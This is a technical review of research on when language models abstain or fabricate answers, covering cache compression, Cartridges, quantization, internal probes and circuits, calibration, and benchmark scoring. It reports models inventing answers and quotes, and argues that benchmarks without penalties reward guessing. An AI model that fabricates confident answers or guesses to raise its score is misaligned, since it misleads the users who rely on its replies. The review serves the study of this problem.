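Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, tested five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on artificial passages, mostly about invented people, places and species. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the key-value cache.

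Moderate eviction did little harm on simple questions. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B kept F1 scores above 90 on short biographies until about 40% of the cache was evicted. Near 90% eviction, fabrication rose sharply in all five models. The researchers call this a "safety cliff" and compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

The cliff appears at 90% compression, the most severe level tested, so it is unclear whether fabrication would level off or keep rising beyond that point. On passages about several people or things, the scores of the smallest and largest Qwen models fell steadily rather than abruptly as compression increased.

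Unlike most of the masking studies, this one counts "unknown" errors, which appear to be abstentions, separately from fabrications. With one of the two eviction methods, the frequency of "unknown" errors varied erratically as compression increased. The models sometimes abstained after eviction, but not reliably enough to prevent the rise in fabrication.

The prompt may have made the models less likely to report that something was missing, because it told them to return only the answer and generate nothing extra. The instruction "Only output an integer" had a similar effect in OpenAI's tests.

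### The global eviction ratio

Eviction can remove a token from one head's record and leave it in another's. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues therefore count how much of the answer has disappeared from every head:

global eviction ratio = answer tokens that no head retains / all answer tokens

Suppose the answer is a novel called *The Shadow of the Pines*, each of the title's five words is one token, and each of three heads keeps one word. If the heads keep "The", "Shadow" and "Pines", two of the five words are missing from every head, so the ratio is 0.4. If all three keep "Shadow", four words are missing from every head and the ratio is 0.8. Each head loses 80% of the title in both cases, but the model keeps three words in the first case and only one in the second.

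The paper also gives a formula that helps explain why moderate compression is fairly safe. If each of k heads independently keeps a token with probability p, the chance that all of them lose it is (1 − p)^k. The results for eight heads are as follows.

| Share of cache evicted | Chance that all eight heads lose a given token |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 43.0% |

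By this calculation, losses could mount quickly near 90% compression without a phase transition. But real heads don't drop tokens independently, and the formula doesn't fit the differences between models well. Qwen2.5 3B has only two key-value heads per layer, so the chance of losing a token would already be 49% at 70% compression. Yet its performance collapsed at about the same compression levels as the other models' did.

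The ratio correlated strongly with fabrication, but both rise with compression, which weakens the evidence that one causes the other. The researchers also saw failures when the ratio was low. In those cases, the answer tokens had survived, but the researchers suggest that the model couldn't use them because too many attention heads were concentrating on the same few other tokens.

### An "I don't know" test in which nothing was deleted

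One of their tasks tests abstention directly. Each passage is a short biography that identifies someone as male or female, and some questions use the wrong pronoun. If the passage describes a man who works as a tour guide, the correct reply to "What does she work as?" is "I don't know".

The researchers compared two setups. In one, eviction happens before the model receives any question. In the other, the prompt lists the possible questions before the passage, so the scoring rule can favour the tokens needed to answer them.

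| F1 score on the pronoun task | Questions not listed | Questions listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.6 | 60.9 |

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues blame the drop on eviction guided by the expected questions, which they think makes a model commit to an answer too early. However, eviction cannot have caused the difference between the pronoun scores, because their table labels these scores as the baseline with 0% compression. Their text calls them "aggregate" performance, but the word seems to refer to averaging over kinds of question, not compression levels. The text also uses it for Llama's 79.6 on another task, which is the average of its scores on two kinds of question, 68.0 and 91.3.

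The list of questions is a more likely cause. On most of the other tasks, adding it changed the scores by two points or less. The prompt includes the sentence "You will be given one of the following questions", which may suggest that each question has an answer. Repeating the test with a warning that some questions have no answer would show whether this explanation is right.

### Cartridges: a trained substitute for the document

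Learned compression can shrink a cache further than eviction with less loss of accuracy on questions about a long document. A leading method, Cartridges, trains a separate set of keys and values for each document. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, examines what happens when the question is not about the document.

To make a Cartridge, a model reads one section of the document at a time and writes questions and answers about it, about 130,000 pairs for each of the long documents. The same model then processes each pair twice, once with the relevant section in its context and once with only the Cartridge. Training adjusts the Cartridge, but not the model's parameters, to make the two sets of next-token predictions as close as possible. At 5% of the original size, a Cartridge for 114,000 tokens of patient records has about 5,700 entries.

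A model with a Cartridge can bring up the document when answering unrelated questions. When Qwen3 4B was asked for the Dalai Lama's birth year with the patient records loaded, it answered 1955 and quoted a sentence from the "text" as support. The records contain no such sentence, and the correct year is 1935.

The researchers then tested abstention with 50 questions for each of two collections, one of patient records and one of scientific papers. The questions came from other documents of the same kind, so the loaded material did not support an answer. The prompt did not mention abstention. The model abstained on 36% to 98% of the questions when given the full collection, no documents or an evicted cache, but on at most 10% when given a Cartridge.

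Fifty questions is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be chance. Even for the closest possible pair of rates, 36% and 10%, the 95% confidence intervals (about 24–50% and 4–21%) do not overlap. Higher accuracy does not explain the gap either, because the model still abstained far less with a Cartridge than with an evicted cache when the two gave similar accuracy on these questions.

The result is less informative about eviction because the test had no answerable questions, so it did not measure whether a model that has lost most of its cache abstains on those too.

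### Why the training encourages answers

Laguna and colleagues trace the broader interference to a one-sided training objective. They describe two requirements for a good substitute:

- On questions about the document, the model should behave as it would with the full document.
- On other questions, it should behave as it would with no document.

Cartridge training measures only how far the model departs from the first requirement. In simplified form, it minimizes

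average over document questions of D(model with the passage, model with the Cartridge)

where D measures the difference between two sets of next-token predictions. Because the questions come from the document, a Cartridge that made the model treat every question as answerable would lose almost nothing in training. That probably explains the lack of abstention. Eviction keeps some of the model's original keys, which an unrelated question can more easily leave unmatched.

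Laguna and colleagues propose two fixes. One mixes general requests into the training and teaches the model with the Cartridge to respond as it would without a document. Even when these requests made up only 1% of the training tokens, the model did better on general knowledge and following instructions, and it referred to the document less often in answers to unrelated questions. The other fix is a router, which compares each question with questions about the document and removes the Cartridge if they are not similar enough. The router kept the Cartridge for more than 90% of relevant questions and removed it for more than 90% of unrelated ones.

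The paper doesn't report whether either fix restores abstention, and they may not. Most general requests have an answer, so training on them may teach the model to ignore an irrelevant document without teaching it to notice when a fact is missing. The router should work well for a question about the Dalai Lama, but a question about another patient resembles those in its reference set, so the router may let it through to the Cartridge. Questions about other patients are the ones on which the model failed to abstain.

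A more direct remedy would be to include training questions about facts that are similar to those in the document but absent from it, with the full-document model's abstentions as the target. But that model's abstention rate would limit how often the trained model learns to abstain.

### When only the key phrase is missing

A model can probably decline a question about an absent patient more easily than one about a patient whose diagnosis alone has been deleted. The absent patient's name matches nothing in the cache. When only the diagnosis is gone, the name, symptoms and treatment still match, so the model finds the right part of the record and may have several plausible answers to choose from among other diagnoses nearby.

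In an example from *Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B is asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The answer is Mike Medavoy, but the compressor drops the few tokens that spell his name while keeping most of the text about the film and the companies. The model then answers "Kevin Smith".

A compressor chose which tokens to keep, and the model received them as an ordinary prompt. In 366 cases, the answer or another necessary name was missing, and the model gave a confident wrong answer in 232 of these cases (63%). Even with 5% of the tokens left, it abstained on only 15% of the questions.

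This fabrication rate is not directly comparable with Apple's results, because the models and questions differ. A cleaner test would ask one model the same question about two versions of one document, one with only Medavoy's name deleted and the other with everything about the film deleted. If the explanation above is right, the model should fabricate more often when only the name is missing, even though more of the document remains.

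Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, who later trained an adapter to abstain in such cases, also tested the original model with an actual compressed cache. When the necessary names had survived, the model answered only 4 of 97 questions correctly. With 80% of the cache intact, it answered 1 of 69 correctly. The overall score implies that it abstained on only about 22% of the questions whose evidence was missing.

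This collapse is surprising because Gu and colleagues removed 75% of a cache with little loss. However, they used a different model, eviction method and tasks, so much of the collapse may be due to this particular setup. Some of the 97 questions may also have been unanswerable, because the cache can keep a name but lose the sentence that connects it to the question. A language model agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% of the 400 examples checked.

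Eviction can remove instructions as well as evidence. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) found that models began to ignore some instructions in a prompt while still following others. An instruction to reply "not found" when the evidence is missing could be lost in the same way, although the paper did not test this. An operator could reduce the risk by protecting the instruction from eviction.

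### Deleting text before a later question

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, often also shorten their context by deleting text. They can use the current question to decide what to keep, but a later question may require text they deleted.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, give the example of a seven-sentence paragraph about Alexander Pushkin. To answer whether he was a published and recognized author, a selection program keeps only the first two sentences. The next question is what was happening to him in 1820, but the program has removed the sentence about his transfer from the capital. If the agent now replies that the text does not say, that is true of the text it has left, even though the original paragraph contained the answer.

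Across 300 paragraphs, they compared this kind of selection with deleting sentences at random, keeping a quarter of the tokens each time. Selection raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on the current question by 11.4 points. On later questions overall, it did no better than random deletion. It did better on those that needed some of the same evidence but worse on those that needed other sentences.

A model can also answer correctly after losing the evidence, which makes the loss harder to detect. In a test on factual claims, the model could answer "true", "false" or "not enough info". It matched the original document's verdict 25.2 points more often with selection than with random deletion. But when the replies were scored against the remaining text, so that "not enough info" was correct if all the evidence for a claim was gone, selection had no detectable advantage. Some of the extra correct verdicts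 probably came from guesses or from what the model learned in training.

*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) describes a similar problem. When a cache is compressed, the final answer may stay correct while the reasoning behind it becomes incomplete or invalid. An operator who checks only whether answers are correct could therefore miss the damage.

### Storing the cache or the model with fewer bits

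Quantization keeps every token but makes the stored numbers less precise. *Faithfulness Is Not Free* (2026) reports that, with one retrieved passage per HotpotQA question, a 4-bit cache lowered the abstention rate from 51.3% to 31.7%. HotpotQA questions usually need two passages, so many of the lost abstentions were probably correct. Across the HotpotQA tests, the 4-bit cache turned 117 right answers wrong and only 24 wrong answers right. An 8-bit cache stayed close to the original cache in accuracy and in how well the passages supported the answers.

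Operators can also quantize the model's weights, which affects abstention less consistently. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) covers 50 combinations of model and method on multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Quantization reduced the number of biased answers in 26 of them, but in 20 of those 26 it also made the model abstain more often on questions that had an answer.

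The largest change was in SmolLM2 1.7B with one 8-bit method. False abstentions rose by 16 percentage points and correct ones by 11, so the model had mainly become more likely to abstain in general. When asked which of two truck drivers had an exclusive credit card, the original model named the wrong man, and the quantized one replied that it could not be determined, although the text gave the answer. The size and direction of the change varied across other models and methods, so an operator would have to test each combination.

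Pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, could also change how often the model abstains. *UniComp* (2026) compares pruned, quantized and distilled models and includes 100 questions from SQuAD 2.0, but it groups them with seven other datasets under "misinformation". The combined score cannot show whether pruning makes a model abstain more or less often.

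## Why a model that detects a gap may still answer

When a model answers a question that its context cannot support, either it did not detect the gap or it detected the gap and answered anyway. The first fault calls for better detection, and the second for better use of what the model already detects. Because the replies look the same in both cases, researchers have to look inside the model to tell which fault occurred.

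### Signs of a gap inside the model

A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a question is answerable, from a model's internal state. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues trained probes for three models on questions with short passages. Each probe read the model's last layer as the model produced the first token of its reply. The table shows how well Google's Flan-T5 and its probe identified unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that were flagged with the share of flags that were correct.

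| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Model's replies, ordinary prompt | 5.7 |
| Model's replies, prompt that allows for unanswerable questions | 85.6 |
| Probe, ordinary prompt | 86.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, the model almost never abstained, although its internal state was enough to identify most of the unanswerable questions. Adding one instruction to the prompt removed this discrepancy. The differences were smaller on SQuAD 2.0, where the model's replies scored 37.3 with the ordinary prompt.

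A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers erased the information from the internal state of another model, Flan-UL2. Its F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model had been using at least some of that information.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a similar signal in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They subtracted a model's average internal state on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones. This gave them a "direction", a list of numbers that can be added to the model's state or subtracted from it. Adding it made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered the rates to 19% and 2%.

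The direction therefore controls how readily a model abstains but does not make it better at telling when it should. Some of this control was guaranteed, because the researchers picked the candidate direction that most favoured the reply "unanswerable". But the direction could also be used to identify unanswerable questions in datasets that were not used to find it, which suggests that it captures something general.

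### The commit-abstain margin

These studies show that the information is often there, but not how the model comes to answer regardless. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the answer in the scores a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is then

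margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

If "The" scores 14 as the first token and "Unfortunately" scores 11, the margin is +3 and the model starts to answer. If the margin is negative, it starts to abstain. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as answers and ended in abstention.

Each attention head and feed-forward layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its final scores from that total. The margin is therefore a constant plus the sum of each component's contribution. The numbers below are invented, and the constant is set to zero.

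| Component | Contribution | Running margin |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention heads | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Middle feed-forward layers | +4.5 | +6.5 |
| Late attention heads | −1.5 | +5.0 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −2.0 | +3.0 |

The late components push 3.5 points towards abstaining, which is too little to cancel the earlier 6.5 points towards answering, so the model answers.

Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. One feed-forward layer, about 70% of the way through the model, added 8.3 points towards answering. Of the 20 components the paper lists, those up to and including that layer added 9.1 points in total, and the later ones subtracted 4.5. The final margin favoured answering by 7.9 points, and the model replied that data sharing and patient engagement can help. The dataset marks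 this question as unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but the reply is hardly a fabrication.

### Ranking questions well and still answering the wrong ones

The margin's AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Suppose two answerable questions have margins of 4 and 1, and two unanswerable ones have margins of 2 and −3. The answerable question has the higher margin in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

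AUROC depends only on the order of the margins. If the answerable questions had margins of 9 and 7 and the unanswerable ones had margins of 4 and 2, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet the model would answer all four. A model can therefore separate the two groups well and still make up answers.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half the questions were unanswerable. The AUROC averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and datasets, where 0.5 is chance. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The table gives averages across the ten models.

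| Dataset | Why a question has no answer | Unanswerable, but model answers | Answerable, but model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage does not support one | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A needed document is missing | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 27% | 29% |

The models wrongly abstained slightly more often than they wrongly answered, although the paper presents its results as an explanation of hallucination. On MuSiQue, where questions require several facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on 74% of the answerable ones. Its AUROC there was 0.875, so its scores separated the two kinds of question well, but it abstained far too readily.

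An average AUROC of 0.81 also means that the unanswerable question had the higher margin in about one pair in five. In some of the 27%, the model probably did not detect the gap at all. A good average does not prove that signs of unanswerability were present in each case, although the paper defines these errors as answering despite such signs.

Subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC also has no clear meaning, because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases and a detection rate measures how many are caught. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) makes this subtraction when it reports a 53-point gap between what Qwen2.5 7B knows and what it does. In that study, a probe of the model separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The model did miss many cases that the probe could have helped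 to catch.

### Finding the components that matter

To find which components drive the decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 72 to 87 promising components per model an adjustable gate, which could let its output through, block it or weaken it. They left the rest of the model unchanged and proceeded as follows:

1. Adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
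2. Starting from those settings, continue with added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stay closed are labelled "abstention-promoting".
3. Return to the settings from step 1 and continue with added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stay open are labelled "commitment-promoting".

Components that simply follow the pressure in both cases don't matter much to the decision. The researchers call the rest the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

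The labels are misleading because they depend on whether a component helps to separate the two kinds of question, not on which way it pushes. In the paper's example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting. By the same rule, a component that subtracts 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones would be labelled commitment-promoting, although it pushes towards abstaining, and does so more strongly on unanswerable questions.

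This weakens the claim that commitment comes before abstention. The components labelled commitment-promoting did tend to come earlier, but in five of the ten models the difference was modest. The running margin, which doesn't depend on the labels, is better evidence. On unanswerable questions, it rose through the first 80% of the layers whether the model went on to answer or abstain. It then fell sharply when the model abstained, but when the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers before falling.

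### Removing parts of the circuit

If the abstention-promoting components hold a model back from answering, removing them should make it answer more. On average it did, changing 17.1% of all test cases from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way.

Two models account for the whole difference. In Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, 53% and 45% of cases changed from abstaining to answering, and very few changed back. In the other eight models, an average of 9.2% of cases changed to answering and 9.5% to abstaining. In four of the ten models, more cases changed to abstaining than to answering.

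Removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more often, when it should have made them abstain more. On average, 31.7% of cases changed to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. The labelling rule probably explains part of this, because it can label a component as commitment-promoting when that component pushes towards abstaining on the right questions.

Damage of any kind might make a model answer, which would help explain why models with masked retrieval heads recommended the beach or the Golden Gate Bridge. A test would remove equally many random components and count how often the model switches from declining to answering, and the reverse. Nguyen and colleagues removed random components, 20 sets for each comparison, but they report only the effect on AUROC.

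| Components removed | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Commitment-promoting | −0.17 |
| Random, same number | −0.069 |
| Abstention-promoting | −0.03 |

The first row shows that the commitment-promoting components matter more than random ones for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, but not whether damaging random components makes a model answer.

The scoring also counts only 17 tokens as abstaining, so a model too damaged to write sensibly would usually be scored as having answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the commitment-promoting components changed 60% of cases to answering and none to abstaining. Without the full replies, nobody can tell how many of these were fluent fabrications and how many were nonsense.

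Strengthening the components produced effects that better matched their labels. Tripling the output of abstention-promoting components lowered the rate of wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised false abstention from 32% to 42%. Tripling the output of commitment-promoting components had the opposite effects. As with Lavi and colleagues' direction, reducing one kind of error increased the other.

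A small classifier trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier trained on equally many random components did no better than the margin. So the circuit holds information that is lost when the model adds everything up. But most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13%. Answers to unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to 25%.

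### A default to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related decision in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognizable concept. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it an unfinished sentence containing the same name, without the chat format, it filled in "pickleball".

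In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default, and an unfamiliar name made them more active. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. Switching on the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced a word such as "Underspecified". However, switching on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required unnaturally strong changes.

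The same mechanism may explain some fabrications. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Some of the known-person features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. His name seems to have activated these features even though the model could not recall a paper he wrote. When asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, the model declined without any intervention.

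In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another, an unknown-name feature, was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. The researchers also strengthened random features as a baseline. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

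The features for known and unknown names were already present in the base model, before any chat training. Training a model to decline may therefore build on an existing ability to recognize names. The unknown-name feature encourages the model to decline, and it also interferes with recall by reducing the attention of heads that normally retrieve facts about a person.

Both studies tested what models remember from training, not what they find in a document. If names in a document have the same effect, recognizing a name could help explain why a model made up an answer when a compressor had deleted only a key phrase, as with the film *UHF*. Nobody seems to have traced these features in such a case.

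Declining for lack of knowledge also overlaps slightly with declining for safety. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found separate directions in Qwen3 4B for ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests. The similarity between these directions was 0.09 to 0.19, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For unrelated directions with the same number of dimensions, the similarity would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.02.

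A small overlap can still affect whether a model fabricates. When asked who played an invented film character, the model gave an uncertain answer. After the researchers subtracted the harmful-request direction, it named an actress who does not exist. Removing a model's safety refusals this way could therefore also make it fabricate more.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default unless something stops it, while the models in Nguyen and colleagues' study lean towards answering until their late layers. These findings are compatible. "By default" means that the "can't answer" features need no special evidence to become active, but they could still affect the output late. The breakdown of the margin counts only what each component adds directly to the final scores, so it leaves out the effect an early component has by switching on a later one. A tendency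 to decline could therefore be present early and affect the margin only near the end. This would also explain why Lavi and colleagues found the clearest signal in the middle layers.

The accounts differ more on what goes wrong. Lindsey and colleagues hold that a familiar name suppresses the signal to abstain, whereas Nguyen and colleagues hold that the signal is present but too weak to overcome the push towards answering. But the margin rises early whether the model ends up answering or abstaining, so the early push can't by itself explain the failures. The main difference is that when the model wrongly answers, the margin's late fall comes later and is too small. This seems to fit suppression at least as well as it fits a contest between two intact signals.

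A model may also miss a gap because it is answering a different question. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that models change the question by filling in missing details or misreading what the user wants. The Karpathy reply also fits this explanation, since the title it gave would be a good answer to a request for a famous paper in his field. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), however, reports that reasoning models often show signs of recognizing that a question is unanswerable while they reason, but still answer it. Both kinds of failure probably occur.

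How obvious the gap is also matters. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of video interpretation, models abstained far more often when a wall or tunnel visibly hid what they needed to see than when the video ended too soon.

### From missing answers to missed ones

The margin describes a decision made at the first token. That suits a model that replies immediately, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its reply and change its decision several times. The circuit studies also used fairly small models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the method on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, where the classifier again did better than the margin, but these are still much smaller than the leading models.

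A more important limit is that the unanswerable questions in these studies had no answer to find. None of the studies hid an answer in a long document, or disabled the heads that would have retrieved it, and then measured the margin. The high rate of false abstention on MuSiQue hints that failed retrieval can end in "not found", because some of those models may have missed a fact or failed to connect two. But they may also have found and connected the facts and abstained anyway.

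Researchers could measure the margin in the masking test proposed earlier, which compares an answer the model cannot reach with one that isn't there. If the margin were higher for the answer it cannot reach, breaking it down by component could show which components made fabrication more likely.

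## Whether a model's confidence tells it when to stop

To abstain at the right times, a model needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a rule for acting on that estimate. The commit-abstain margin ranks questions fairly well, but it is not a probability, so a margin of +3 could correspond to a 60% or a 95% chance of being right. Other measures of confidence run from 0 to 100%, so researchers can compare them directly with how often the answers are right.

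### Calibration, coverage and error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. To compute it, researchers group the answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The figures below are invented.

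| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
| 40% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.14. This model is overconfident at every level, but its confidence is still useful because more confident answers are right more often. If it abstains when its confidence is below some cutoff, its coverage (the share of questions it answers) falls, and it gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

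| Answers only if confidence is at least | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 55 | 45 | 45% |
| 70% | 70% | 49 | 21 | 30% |
| 90% | 40% | 34 | 6 | 15% |

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to keep. If the model gave every answer 55% confidence and 55% of them were right, its ECE would be zero, but its right and wrong answers would have the same confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has perfect calibration, and a model that is always right and always reports 0% has the worst possible calibration. ECE therefore doesn't measure how often a model fabricates.

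### Where the confidence figure comes from

The most direct source of a confidence estimate is the probability the model gives each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but *Confidence over Time* (2026) points out that the product is smaller for longer answers, whether or not they are right. Ten tokens at 95% each come to 60%, and fifty come to 8%. Averaging the token probabilities avoids this, but the average can also mislead. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the average's expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.2 near the start of long replies to above 0.5 near the end.

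Training can also make token probabilities less reliable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four small open model families. After training on preferences between replies, the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by nine percentage points on average, while their accuracy hardly changed.

A simpler method, which also works with closed models, is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. The answers tend to be too high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Average confidence was 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an ECE of 0.50, and 91% for GPT-4.1 mini, with an ECE of 0.84, so GPT-4.1 mini was probably right less than a tenth of the time.

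The third method asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, the measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compares meanings instead of words. "$2,400" and "2,400 dollars a month" count as the same answer because each implies the other. If p is the share of answers with a given meaning, then

semantic entropy = −(sum of p · ln p over all the meanings)

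Suppose six of ten replies give a rent of $2,400, three give $2,600 and one gives $3,100. The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

A model that invents a random passphrase each time it is asked will have high semantic entropy. But if it copies the rent from the same wrong lease ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. Checking whether answers agree therefore detects arbitrary errors better than consistent ones, which distractors like the wrong lease can cause.

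### When a guess pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points:

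| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 |

With no penalty, t is 0 and the expected score is p. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, which is more than the model gets for abstaining.

The invented model above would score 55 without a penalty if it answered everything, and 34 if it answered only at 90% confidence. With a penalty of 3, the same two policies would score −80 and +16. But the rule depends on good calibration. At t = 0.6, a wrong answer costs 1.5 points, and the model would answer the 30 questions on which it is 70% confident, get half of them wrong, and lose a net 7.5 points on them. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about an equivalent rule, the scoring gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure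 that it knows its chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers help explain why models still fabricate. On these benchmarks, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains, and developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under its grading instructions, though, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors would get 5 or 6.

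Researchers tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no scoring rule and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

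With no rule stated, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could choose whether to answer, so its abstentions were far from random.

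### Telling models the cost of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. They worded the prompts to reward abstaining instead. At a threshold of 0.75, an abstention earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

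Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. The scores give a rough lower bound on the increase, assuming that a model gets no more answers right when it may abstain than when it must guess.

| Model | Abstention with no rule | Abstention with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | at least 4% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | at least 18% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | at least 24% |
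| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | at least 22% |

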